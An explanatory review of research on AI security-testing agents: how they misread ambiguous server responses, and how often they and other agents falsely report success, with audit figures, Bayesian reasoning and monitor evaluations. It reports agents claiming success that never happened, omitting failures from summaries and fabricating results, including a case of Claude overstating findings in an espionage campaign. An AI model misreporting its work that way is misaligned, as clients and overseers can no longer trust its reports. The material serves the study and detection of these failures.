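# How AI agents read unclear feedback in security testing, and whether they check their results

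## How security-testing agents act on feedback

Penetration testing is the practice of attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. NIST's *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes evaluators who "mimic real-world attacks" and mostly look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than a single flaw would. Permission makes the practice lawful. Before a test starts, the tester and the client agree on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints on how the testing will proceed. In Britain, companies that test public bodies and critical infrastructure can work under a scheme called CHECK. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) page on the scheme, *CHECK penetration testing*, defines a penetration test as a method for "gaining assurance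 in the security of an IT system". The client is therefore paying for a report it can rely on, and a wrong claim in that report does harm even if the testing did none.

Security testing is slow, so researchers have built agents to do part or all of it. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry figure of 80 hours for an average test, with some tests taking several hundred. In this field, an agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, runs it through a tool and reads the result. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. A trajectory is the full record of one run, from the first action to the final report.

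### The loop

A security-testing agent starts with a hypothesis, such as that a login form passes whatever the visitor types straight into a database. It sends a request that should get a different response if the hypothesis is true. The agent interprets the server's response, then revises the request, turns to another hypothesis or writes up a finding. Human testers work similarly. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated rounds in which testers form attack hypotheses, run exploits (requests or programs that use a flaw), verify the impact and document their findings. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, divides a test into five phases: finding the target, confirming where it is open to attack, obtaining prerequisites such as a login session, triggering the flaw, and verifying the result.

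Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, write the middle of this loop as two functions:

next weakness = decide(list of weaknesses, last weakness tried, last response)

revised exploit = revise(current response, current exploit)

The agent uses the target's response to decide where to go next and how to repair a failed attempt. The loop can end when the target is compromised, when every candidate exploit has failed repeatedly, or when a change in the environment forces a fresh survey of the target. The scheme has no separate function for reading the responses to judge which of these has happened, so in practice the agent does it.

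*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the agent that chooses the probes also decides what the responses prove. Each response therefore guides the agent's next action and supports its final claim. A misreading can lead to the wrong next action and can also reappear in the report as evidence. An agent can also send many requests and learn nothing, if the responses would look the same whether or not the flaw exists.

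### Responses with more than one explanation

Feedback is ambiguous when two or more explanations would make the response about equally likely. Web servers often give ambiguous feedback, partly because HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests, reduces the outcome of each request to a three-digit status code. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for these codes, defines many of them broadly enough to cover quite different events.

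The general server error, code 500, means only that an unexpected condition kept the server from fulfilling the request. MDN Web Docs' *500 Internal Server Error* lists misconfiguration, exhausted memory, an unhandled exception and wrong file permissions among the causes. A successful exploit can produce a 500 if the injected command runs but the application then fails to build a normal page around the result. The same code can appear when a malformed exploit crashes the program that parses the request before anything reaches the flaw, or when the server was already failing. Code 504 means that a gateway received no timely reply from the machine behind it, which may still be carrying out the request.

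A server usually refuses a login with code 401 or 403. The credentials may be wrong, the flaw that the agent hoped to use may not exist, or the flaw may be real but a filter blocked this particular form of the request. Fielding notes that a server may forbid a request for reasons unrelated to the credentials, and that it may send 404, "not found", to hide that a page exists. According to MDN Web Docs' *403 Forbidden*, logging in again makes no difference after a 403, whereas the HTTP standard allows the client to try again with different credentials. An agent that follows MDN's account could give up too early.

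Empty results are hard to interpret because they often come with HTTP status code 200, which signals success. An empty result may mean that there is nothing to find, that the search never reached the database, or that the exploit ran but had no way to send its output back. Yu and colleagues describe an example of the last case in their audit of agent trajectories. The agent used a flaw in the target to run a command that wrote a number to a file. The command worked, but when the agent tried to read the file through the same flaw, it got only an ordinary page.

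A timeout gives the agent no response to interpret. A firewall may have dropped the request, the service may be slow, or the server may have carried out the request but the reply was lost. Fielding therefore advises clients not to automatically repeat a request that has a further effect when sent twice, unless they can tell that the first one never took effect or know that a repeat is harmless. An agent that retries without checking might create a second account or overwrite the evidence that the first attempt succeeded.

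A redirect sends the client to another address. After a login attempt, that address may be the user's home page if the login worked, or the login form again if it failed. Many tools follow redirects automatically, so the agent may see only a final page with code 200 and miss that the server rejected the request. *From Capabilities to Performance*, a 2025 evaluation of testing agents, suggests that the agent fetch only the response headers, or follow the redirect with more detailed logging, instead of resending the same request. The reply to a headers-only request never includes a page, so the agent can't infer anything from the page's absence.

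An agent may receive truncated output because the connection broke partway through a reply, or because the harness cut a long reply to fit the amount of text the model can take in. If the agent searches that output for a password and finds none, it still doesn't know whether the missing part contained one.

### Three errors

A false success is a report that a task was completed when the state of the system shows it was not. In one run that Yu and colleagues audited, PentestGPT, a testing assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (since superseded), had to make the target run a command that prints the current user's name. The server returned a 500 error and no name, but PentestGPT continued to later steps as if the command had run.

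The opposite error is to rule out a flaw that exists. Chen and colleagues built a test bed that can cause this error, using software that sits between the agent and a deliberately vulnerable web shop. The software replaces selected responses after the shop has processed the request. In one case, the shop accepts a login that exploits a flaw and issues a valid token, but the agent sees a 401 code and a message about an invalid email or password. In another, a search that exploits the same kind of flaw appears to return nothing. An agent that took either response at face value could wrongly conclude that the flaw was absent.

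In a misattributed failure, the attempt does fail, but the agent blames the wrong cause. EnIGMA, an agent built for hacking competitions, once mistook a flaw in Zabbix, a monitoring program, for a flaw in phpMyAdmin, a database tool. It then tried a series of possible phpMyAdmin addresses, as though only the page were wrong. In another run, EnIGMA met repeated timeouts, switched to checking the connection and guessing protocols, and never returned to the exploit. Yu and colleagues ran every target in a controlled environment, so a network fault is a less likely cause of the timeouts than a badly formed request or a slow service.

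The three errors have different consequences. A false success can send a client's engineers after a problem nobody has demonstrated, and it can end the search early because the agent concludes it has finished. If the agent wrongly rules out a real flaw, the flaw stays open. Misattribution mostly wastes effort, though it can lead to a missed flaw if the agent drops a good hypothesis because of a fault in its own request. It is also the hardest to count. A researcher who knows the true state of the target can check the final report against it, but has to read the trajectory to see what the agent identified as the cause of each failure.

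### Flags and postconditions

To tell a real success from a false one, a researcher needs evidence that would exist only if the exploit worked. In hacking competitions, this evidence is a flag, a secret string that the organisers place where only a successful exploit could reach it. A contestant who submits the right string has very probably broken in, as long as the string is hard to guess and can't be obtained another way. Even when an agent produced the required output, Yu and colleagues rejected the result if the agent had guessed it, written it into its own script, or reached it by a route unrelated to the flaw under test.

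Clients do not usually plant flags in their own systems, but a tester can check a postcondition, which is a state that must hold if an action worked. If an exploit was supposed to create a file, the file should exist; if a login succeeded, a protected page should open. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) proposes attaching to every tool a statement of the state it requires beforehand and the effects to expect afterwards. HTTP's PUT request, for example, stores a document at a given address, and a later request for that address should return an equivalent document. Fielding adds that this is not guaranteed, because another user or the server's own processing may have changed the document. A check can therefore fail even though the action worked. It can also pass when the action failed, if the expected file was already there, so the agent should check before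 the action as well as after it.

In an open-ended test, defining success takes judgement. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu and colleagues contrast competitions, where a flag confirms success, with real engagements, where the tester must decide whether the evidence is enough to support a finding. To score findings, they identified each one by the target's address, the point of exploitation and the result, then checked it against the record of what had been executed. A report can be right about some of these details and wrong about others.

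### How far one response should move an estimate

Most responses fall well short of a flag. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for updating an estimate on new evidence, gives a way to measure how far short:

P(worked | response) = P(response | worked) × P(worked) ÷ P(response)

Here P(worked) is the prior, the chance that the exploit worked as judged before the response came in. The vertical bar means "given". The same rule is easier to use with odds:

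odds after the response = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a given response if the exploit worked, divided by the chance of seeing it if the exploit failed. Ambiguous feedback has a ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the odds that the exploit worked.

Suppose an exploit has a 5% chance of having worked, and that a server error appears in 60% of successes and 30% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 work and 950 fail. The successes produce 30 server errors and the failures produce 285, so only 30 of the 315 errors, about 9.5%, come from an exploit that worked. Seeing an error therefore doubles the odds of success, from 1:19 to 2:19, but failure is still about nine times as likely. Without an error, the chance of success would drop to about 2.9%, so neither result is conclusive.

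An agent can go wrong here by treating the 60% as the chance of success given an error, when it is the chance of an error given success. It can also start from too high a prior. With a prior of 50%, the same error would raise the chance of success to 67%, and an agent prone to confirmation bias (seeking or reading evidence in ways that favour a belief it already holds) may reach that figure without noticing. The agent can also count the same evidence more than once. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 2, would together raise the 5% to about 63%. But if a server always answers the same request in the same way, five copies of one error count as only one piece of evidence.

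A flag is much stronger evidence of success. If the planted string appears in 90% of successful attempts and in one in 10,000 failed ones, the likelihood ratio is 9,000, and finding the string raises the probability of success from 5% to about 99.8%.

Agents seldom know these percentages, but they can often estimate the most important figure, which is how often a failed attempt produces the same response. As a control, they can send a harmless request that is malformed in a similar way. If it triggers the same server error, the error is very weak evidence that the exploit worked.

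Researchers disagree about why agents misread responses and what to do about it. Some think agents know too little about attacks and lose track of what they learned earlier in a run, as Shen and colleagues argued of early systems. On this view, better models and better engineering should remove most of the errors. Others think that agents, however skilled, hold on to their first hypothesis and bend later evidence to fit it. Others blame unclear tools and cite results such as those in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), where persistently misleading feedback could leave agents worse off than no feedback. A fourth view is that an agent should not judge its own success, and Yu and colleagues call for an independent gate that checks each claim against the raw evidence.

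## How often agents report success that did not happen

False reports of success are the easiest errors to count when agents handle unclear feedback, because a researcher who controls the target can check each claim against what happened. Yu and colleagues checked the claims of three security-testing systems this way. In 360 runs, the systems claimed 132 successes, of which 69 were valid and almost half were not.

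### The audit of 360 runs

Yu and colleagues set 20 tasks, each on its own target with a known flaw. The flaws date from 2014 to 2023, and most affect web software. The agent received access details for the target, the flaw's number in CVE (the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) and an objective, such as reading a specific file or returning the output of a command. It did not receive the source code or the criteria for a valid success. The tasks therefore measure whether an agent can exploit a published flaw on a live target, rather than whether it can find unknown flaws.

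One of the three systems, PentestGPT, proposes commands for a person to run. In the audit, that person only ran them and returned the output. PentestAgent, an open-source project separate from Shen and colleagues' system of the same name, runs its own commands in a simple loop. EnIGMA also runs by itself, but its developers designed it for hacking competitions. Yu and colleagues did not change the systems' prompts or workflows. They paired each system with GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5.1, and ran every task three times with each pairing. Newer models have since superseded both, so the rates describe an earlier generation of agents.

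The researchers read all 360 trajectories to decide which runs succeeded. A run passed only if the record contained the specific evidence the task called for and the agent had obtained it by exploiting the named flaw. Unsupported claims, guesses and evidence obtained by unrelated routes did not count.

This rule covers how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself, so the 63 invalid claims have different causes. Some agents misread a response, while others guessed or took a wrong route to real data and may have read every response correctly. Yu and colleagues do not break the claims down by cause, so 63 is an upper limit on the number of final claims that were based on misread feedback.

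A client might also want to know whether the agent disclosed how it got its result. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts a completion report as faithful if the agent clearly discloses that it used a substitute source, and as unfaithful if it lets the user believe it followed the instructions. By that standard, an agent that broke in through a different flaw and said so would have reported honestly, though it would still fail the audit.

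Pass or fail says little about how far a run got, so Yu and colleagues also divided each task into between four and nine milestones. For one of the shorter tasks, these were finding the exposed component, confirming that it could be reached, triggering the flaw and extracting the command's output. Agents could reach a milestone by any suitable method, but they earned nothing for repeated ineffective attempts or unsupported claims. The score for a run is:

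progress = milestones validly completed ÷ milestones in the task

Average scores ranged from 0.42 for PentestGPT with GPT-4.1 to 0.60 for PentestAgent with GPT-5.1. PentestGPT with GPT-5.1 averaged 0.565, although only a quarter of its runs succeeded. A successful run scores 1, so this combination's failed runs must have averaged about 0.42. Many failed runs therefore contain real progress, which someone skimming the log could easily take as support for a false claim of success at the end.

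### Nine causes of failure

Two of the researchers independently read 60 of the 291 failed runs and noted what went wrong. They merged their notes into nine root causes, then labelled every failed run with them. A run could have several labels, so the shares below add up to far more than 100%.

| Root cause | What the agent does | Share of failed runs | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced flaw | Ties the flaw to the wrong page, component or precondition | 42.6% | 0.90 |
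| Faulty exploit | Knows the flaw but cannot build a working procedure | 80.8% | 0.59 |
| Drift | Leaves the promising path for side tasks | 56.0% | 0.83 |
| Repetition within a run | Retries something that has already failed | 66.7% | 0.70 |
| Repetition across runs | Returns to a path that failed in an earlier run | 35.7% | 0.77 |
| Tool misuse | Picks a relevant tool but uses it wrongly | 39.9% | 0.73 |
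| Wrong picture of the environment | Relies on commands or files that are not there | 56.4% | 0.57 |
| Missing final evidence | Gets partway in but cannot produce the required output | 7.9% | 0.65 |
| Mistaken success criterion | Treats weak or incomplete evidence as success | 49.8% | 0.64 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa for the 60 shared runs. Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

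kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On mistaken success criteria, the annotators gave the same answer for 82% of the runs, so they differed on about 11 of the 60. Over the full set of failed runs, kappa averaged 0.65 across the nine causes and raw agreement 85%. A third expert joined them to settle disputes by majority vote. Another pair of annotators might well have reached a figure several points away from 49.8%, but probably not one low enough to make the error rare. The published agreement figures cover causes and phases of failure, but not the verdicts on whether a success was valid. Those verdicts should need less judgement because they depend on whether the required output is in the record.

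Some of this trouble occurred even when the response was clear. In one run, EnIGMA tried to edit a script and received a message that its changes had "NOT been applied", with a warning not to repeat the command, but it later repeated the command. Two-thirds of failed runs contained this general kind of repetition, often after the agent had drifted from a promising approach. In about three-quarters of the runs with such drift, the agent also retried things that had already failed.

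The figure for repetition across runs deserves less weight. Yu and colleagues ran the three attempts at each task independently, so an agent had no record of its earlier attempts to learn from. The repetition is therefore poor evidence of weak memory, which is how they interpret it.

Agents also made feedback less clear than it needed to be. PentestAgent once passed a target's response straight to a text-processing program that was not installed. The shell returned an error about the missing program, so the output did not show how the target had reacted to the exploit.

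### Why verification errors are common but rarely the main failure

Yu and colleagues also assigned each failed run to the one phase that mainly caused the failure. In 114 runs (39.2%) the agent got stuck confirming where the target was open to attack, and in 102 (35.1%) it got stuck triggering the flaw. Another 46 runs (15.8%) failed on prerequisites such as a login session, and 18 (6.2%) failed while the agent was still finding the target. Verifying the result was the main point of failure in only 11 runs (3.8%).

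That is compatible with mistaken success criteria in half of the failed runs, because the two figures count different things. The researchers applied a cause label if the mistake appeared anywhere in the run, but they based the phase label on the main obstacle that blocked the agent, using the original problem rather than its later effects. If an agent attacks the wrong page, gets an error and takes the error as proof that the attack worked, its run receives the label for a mistaken success criterion, but the main failure belongs to the earlier phase, when the agent chose the page. Reading the error correctly would have made the agent's report accurate, but it would not have produced a working exploit.

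Many verification errors happened before the final report. Agents accepted weak evidence in half of the 291 failed runs, or about 145, but only 63 runs ended in an invalid claim of success. So in at least 82 runs, the agent accepted weak evidence at some point but did not finish with an invalid claim. PentestGPT made this kind of mistake when it treated a server error as a successful command, as described earlier.

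Such errors could harm the rest of the run as well as make the report misleading. An agent that believes a step worked has no reason to repair it, and its next steps depend on something that never happened. Yu and colleagues did not rerun the failed runs with the error corrected, so the labels cannot show how many would have succeeded if the agent had read the feedback correctly. Only tests that add a verifier can measure that.

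### Differences between systems and models

The rate of verification errors depended heavily on the system around the model. Each row of the table below covers 60 runs, and the last two columns give shares of the failed runs.

| System and model | Valid successes | Tasks solved at least once in three tries | Mistaken success criterion | Repetition within a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 15% | 32.1% | 51.8% |
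| PentestGPT, GPT-5.1 | 15 | 35% | 6.7% | 82.2% |
| PentestAgent, GPT-4.1 | 6 | 25% | 48.1% | 75.9% |
| PentestAgent, GPT-5.1 | 19 | 50% | 41.5% | 39.0% |
| EnIGMA, GPT-4.1 | 13 | 45% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| EnIGMA, GPT-5.1 | 12 | 45% | 89.6% | 64.6% |

PentestGPT made verification errors in 18 of its 56 failed runs with GPT-4.1, but in only 3 of 45 with the newer GPT-5.1. EnIGMA made them in 38 of 47 failed runs with GPT-4.1 and 43 of 48 with GPT-5.1. The five extra runs could easily be due to chance, particularly because the runs repeat the same 20 tasks. It is safer to conclude that GPT-5.1 did not fix EnIGMA's problem than that it made the problem worse.

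PentestAgent falls between the two. Its valid successes roughly tripled with GPT-5.1, but the share of its failed runs with a verification error fell only from 48.1% to 41.5%. An agent could also improve on one error and get worse on another. With the newer model, PentestGPT nearly stopped accepting weak evidence, but the share of its failures that involved repetition within a run rose from about half to more than four-fifths.

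When a better model solves more tasks, the runs that still fail are probably the harder ones, so the shares in the two rows for a system describe different mixes of failures. The overall figure of 49.8% also depends heavily on which systems were included. EnIGMA accounts for 81 of the roughly 145 runs with a verification error, and without it the share would be about 33%.

Yu and colleagues suggest that once EnIGMA commits to the wrong part of a target, its repair cycle keeps refining the same bad attempt. EnIGMA's origin in competitions may also matter, because a flag normally confirms success there, whereas many of these tasks required ordinary command output. The audit cannot separate these explanations because the systems differ in their prompts, tools and memory, and a person runs PentestGPT's commands.

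### False success outside security testing

Agents also wrongly report success in tasks unrelated to hacking. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied this in two sets of simulated tasks where a program can check the outcome without relying on the agent's report.

One of them, tau2-bench, places agents in customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A program compares the final state of the system with the state the task required, so an agent that promises a refund fails if the refund was never issued. Agents from eight model families produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for signs that it claimed success, such as the word "successfully", or admitted failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 messages with both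 kinds of sign or neither. A human check of 200 runs from the first two groups agreed with the automatic labels 91.5% of the time.

The other set, AppWorld, has coding agents carry out chores in simulated apps, such as those for shopping, payments and music. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so there is no need to interpret its language. Tests then examine the state of the apps. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), excluding runs that stopped without a recorded status and two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished. The models, which include GPT-4o, are several generations old.

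Most claims of success can be true even when an agent reports a high share of its failures as successes. The table below uses the published counts to calculate both the share of failures reported as successes and the share of success claims that were false. The calculations assume that the tau2-bench agents reported success whenever they succeeded, and they count AppWorld runs with no recorded status as failures.

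| Setting | Claims of success | Invalid or false claims | Share of claims | Share of all failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing (Yu and colleagues) | 132 | 63 | 48% | 22% |
| tau2-bench (Advani) | about 8,760 | 616 | 7% | 36% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs (Advani) | 2,014 | 1,425 | 71% | 49% |

The tau2-bench agents reported a larger share of their failures as successes than the security agents did, but they succeeded in 82% of runs, so their claims of success were usually true. The security agents succeeded in only 19% of runs. The prior had the same effect in the earlier calculation, where it made a server error weak evidence. A client who receives a report needs to know what share of claimed successes are false, which depends on both how often the agent succeeds and how often it reports a failure as a success.

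Models varied widely in how often they falsely claimed success. On tau2-bench, GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. On AppWorld, the rate ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. The two benchmarks use different tasks, agents and ways of recognising a claim, so a combined range of 13–89% would not show how GPT-5.2 ranks against DeepSeekCoder.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking was trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani found that in these runs it reasoned about why the action should have worked and did not check whether it had. Its reasoning averaged 1,274 characters in its false successes, against 486 for other models. Long reasoning therefore does not prevent false success, but the data cannot establish whether reasoning causes false success, because they cover one model and include no version that skips the reasoning for comparison.

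On AppWorld, false claims of success made up 88% of failures with a recorded status at the lowest difficulty level and 70% at the highest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. The agents that falsely claimed success seem to have stopped early, after exploring the apps only briefly.

### The low rate in telecoms

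In the telecoms tasks in tau2-bench, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and about 47% in the retail tasks. Advani also gives a wider range of 44% to 52% for those two domains. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the state of the system. In telecoms, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check what the agent has done. This may be why agents make fewer false claims there, but the comparison does not prove it.

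The comparison is not controlled, however, because the domains differ in much more than who can check the result. The telecoms tasks involve troubleshooting devices, while the others involve refunds, bookings and returns. Troubleshooting may more naturally end in a transfer to a human, which counts as an honest failure. Several of the phrases used to identify claims of success mention refunds, reservations or orders, so the search may have missed some false claims about phones. The 3% also represents 15 cases in one domain. Advani presents the contrast as an observation and calls for more environments of this type. A controlled test would give agents the same tasks twice and change only whether the customer could see the result.

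### Whether another model can spot a false success

A company that can't check every outcome might use a second model to judge from the transcript whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested this with five models and five prompt styles, measuring performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

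The best result on tau2-bench was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved as the judge when Advani removed the agent's final message from the transcript. The same judge achieved 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so lack of information about the task was not the main difficulty.

The agent's tone appears to have influenced the judges. Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge that tracked the outcome would have rated them equally and scored about 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they consistently rated runs higher when the agent claimed success.

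The AppWorld results are weaker evidence against judges than they look. The best score was 0.54, but the test set held only failed runs. The agent falsely claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no, so even a perfect judge would have scored close to 0.5.

Advani recommends a cheaper monitor, a small classifier trained on the words in each run. It scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen in training. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Those last two figures do not compare like with like. The share of false successes in each test set follows from the published results:

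share of false successes = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the proportion of flagged runs that were false successes, and recall is the proportion of false successes that the monitor flagged. The proportion of all runs that were false successes is therefore the proportion flagged times precision, divided by recall. This is 0.10 × 0.50 ÷ 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier and 0.10 × 0.58 ÷ 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. The classifier still has the better AUROC, which does not depend on how common false successes are, but the "4–8×" advantage that Advani reports is inflated.

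The classifier reads only text and does not check the system itself, and its score dropped to about 0.69 or lower when it was moved between the airline and the retailer. Xu and colleagues instead trained a detector on the internal activity of three small open models. On average, it beat their best model judge by 0.086 in AUROC. They balanced their data between faithful and unfaithful reports, so the 940 unfaithful reports among their 3,210 runs don't indicate how common the problem is.

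### Real operations and newer models

False claims have also hampered real attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a state-sponsored group that used Claude to break into organisations. It says Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Some of the credentials Claude claimed to have obtained did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic gives no rate for these false claims.

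More recent models seem to do better on general tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task. In tests of the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic asked models to summarize transcripts of coding work that contained obvious failures, such as failing tests. Most older Claude models left out the failures more than half the time, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did so much less often. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary coding, because Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model had misled the user.

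The improvement was uneven. When Anthropic asked models to use tools they did not have, Mythos 5 avoided making up results in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8.

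## The view that misread feedback reflects limited skill

The recent fall in false claims fits the view that agents misread responses because they lack skill, and that better models and harnesses can provide it. Experienced testers know which programs return a server error when a request is malformed. They remember whether a harmless request produced the same error earlier, and they have tools that show the whole reply. An agent that lacks the knowledge, the memory or the tools will misjudge how much a response proves, even if it isn't biased towards one answer.

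### Lost context in 2023

An early count of failures suggested that the models' memory was a problem. In *PENTESTGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard direct attacks on 13 practice machines. Certified testers ran the commands the models proposed, even obviously wrong ones, and reported the results back. GPT-4 fully compromised five machines, Bard two and GPT-3.5 one.

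Across 195 trials, the most common cause of failure was lost session context, which Deng and colleagues recorded 74 times. The conversation outgrew the amount of text the model could process, and important early results dropped out. The models also misread the output of scanning tools 40 times and source code 37 times. The published causes add up to 285, so some trials had more than one, and lost context may have caused some of the misreadings. GPT-4 misread scans half as often as Bard (9 times against 18), but it misread source code about as often (11 against 10).

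Deng and colleagues then built PentestGPT, the assistant that Yu and colleagues later audited. One model session keeps a tree of finished and pending tasks, another writes the commands, and a third condenses tool output for the planner. PentestGPT completed 58.6% more subtasks than GPT-4 used directly. A harness could evidently make up for some weaknesses of 2023 models, but an agent can complete more subtasks without reading responses more accurately.

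### How much better tooling repairs

A team that included some of the same researchers returned to the question in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* and classified 200 failed trajectories, 40 from each of five systems. They called a failure a capability gap if the agent described the right attack but lacked the tool for it or got the command wrong. If the agent had already used its tools successfully in the same run, they called the failure a complexity barrier and attributed it to planning or to the agent losing track of what it had found.

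| Cause | Group | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | Capability gap | 26% |
| Misparsed output or missing knowledge | Capability gap | 16% |
| Forgetting earlier findings | Complexity barrier | 18% |
| Committing too early to one path | Complexity barrier | 16% |
| Exploring too much or too little before attacking | Complexity barrier | 12% |
| Losing the thread between stages | Complexity barrier | 12% |

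Capability gaps make up 42% of the failures and complexity barriers 58%. The classification groups misparsed output with missing knowledge, so misparsed output accounts for at most 16% of the failures. Other misreadings may fall under different categories. For example, an agent can commit too early because it took a weak response as confirmation.

To test whether engineering could close the capability gaps, the researchers gave PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, the documentation for tools it had lacked. Its completion rate on XBOW, a set of 104 web-hacking challenges, rose from 27% to 38%, which eliminated about 15% of its failures. A fuller set of tool interfaces, tested with GPT-5.2, raised completion from 54% to 68%, eliminating about 30% of failures. Both gains are smaller than the researchers' classification would suggest, since it attributes 68% of XBOW failures to gaps that better tooling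 resolves. The classification covers several systems and models, so the comparison is rough, but it probably overstates how much tooling can fix.

Replacing the model helped PentestGPT more than the documentation did. Its score rose from 27% with GPT-4o to 42% with GPT-5. All five systems improved, with scores rising from 27–39% to 40–49%. The researchers conclude that many older harness features, such as summaries of earlier output, made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

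PentestGPT v2's developers doubt that better models alone will remove the complexity barriers, which they trace to agents' inability to judge how hard a path is. Their system estimates difficulty from the number of steps left, the strength of the evidence, the amount of context used and the record of past attempts. In a controlled test, adding difficulty estimates to agents cut the rate of complexity failures from 58% to 27%. This supports the broad form of the skill view, in which improvement comes from better harnesses as well as better models.

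The method worked on one machine and failed on another. On the first, the original PentestGPT obtained password hashes and failed 47 times to crack them, although the format of one hash pointed to a different way in. PentestGPT v2 changed course after repeated failures, looked up the format and got in. On the second machine, PentestGPT v2 correctly identified an undocumented service but dropped the path after failing three times to exploit it, even though the service was the way in. Three failures are ambiguous evidence because they are likely both when a path is impossible and when the agent has not yet worked out how to use it.

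### Wrong explanations and unused findings

Missing knowledge can also lead an agent to blame the wrong cause. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a group of GPT-4o agents that receive the target's source code and the type and location of a suspected flaw. AXE exploited 12 of 40 known web flaws within five runs, compared with 4 for a version without this information. An automated check after each attempt showed whether the exploit had worked, so AXE had little chance of wrongly reporting success, but it still had to work out why an attempt had failed.

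Two of the researchers read 25 of the 28 failed runs, excluding three that did not suit the set-up. In 15 of the 25 (60%), AXE misunderstood what the flaw allowed. It made wrong assumptions about logins or permissions in six runs, took the flaw's general category too literally in four, assumed defences that did not exist in three, and declared the flaw unexploitable too soon in two. AXE also attacked the wrong entry point or used the wrong kind of request in 11 runs, and skipped necessary preparation in 11. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

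An agent can misunderstand a flaw from its description and source code before it sends anything, so the 60% does not measure how often agents misread responses. The imagined defences and the premature verdicts are closer to misread feedback, and they account for five of the 25 runs.

In one run, AXE sent malformed requests, saw no sign of an effect and wrongly concluded that defences on the target had blocked them. It then sent more requests with the same fault. A more skilled agent might have built a valid request, or first checked that a harmless one produced a visible response. In another run, the feedback was much clearer and indicated that the current configuration blocked the attack, but the planning agent kept ordering the same attack without looking for the settings involved. Sajadi and colleagues observe that the agents tended to make assumptions instead of testing them, which also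 fits the rival explanation of biased reasoning.

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, found that the choice of model had a similarly large effect. They solved 30 XBOW challenges by hand to see where agents went wrong. In the same simple harness, GPT-4.1 solved 9 and GPT-5 solved 19 at least once in three tries. With an evaluator and a planner added, GPT-5 still solved 19, but it succeeded in 53 of 90 runs instead of 45. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also solved 19 using Opus 4.5, with one try at each.

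Some of the remaining failures came from missing tools. Three challenges required a browser to run a script inside a web page, and one required several simultaneous actions, which the researchers' own agents could not perform. Without a browser, an agent can neither finish the exploit nor check whether its script would run. Other failures involved reasoning, such as not noticing that an application's normal workflow could be abused. The planner named the right type of flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the agents turned 19 of those into working exploits.

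Bouchari and colleagues have no category for misread output, but two of their published traces show something similar. In one, the agent confirmed at step 9 that it could open order receipts that should have been off limits. It then spent six steps guessing at unrelated pages before it returned to the receipts and found the flag. In the other, the agent found a way past a filter but searched the site's image files for the flag instead of using it. In both traces, the agent seems to have read the key response correctly and then failed to act on it. The missing browser may partly explain the second failure.

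### Memory on newer systems

*From Capabilities to Performance* evaluated older agents and reports that memory, in the form of a shared record of earlier results, raised the share of subtasks completed by 4.2 to 13.7 percentage points, depending on the agent. Four other additions, including better planning and messages between modules, raised it further. For all three agents, the starting score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. The gains therefore look like steps in a cumulative series, in which the order of the additions could affect the size of each gain. A final score of 100% is also hard to reconcile with other results for models of that period.

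*From Capabilities to Performance* also gives a plainer example of limited skill. In its tests on captured network traffic, models consistently overlooked login prompts, even where the username and password appeared in readable text. The models didn't need to remember earlier steps to recognise these prompts.

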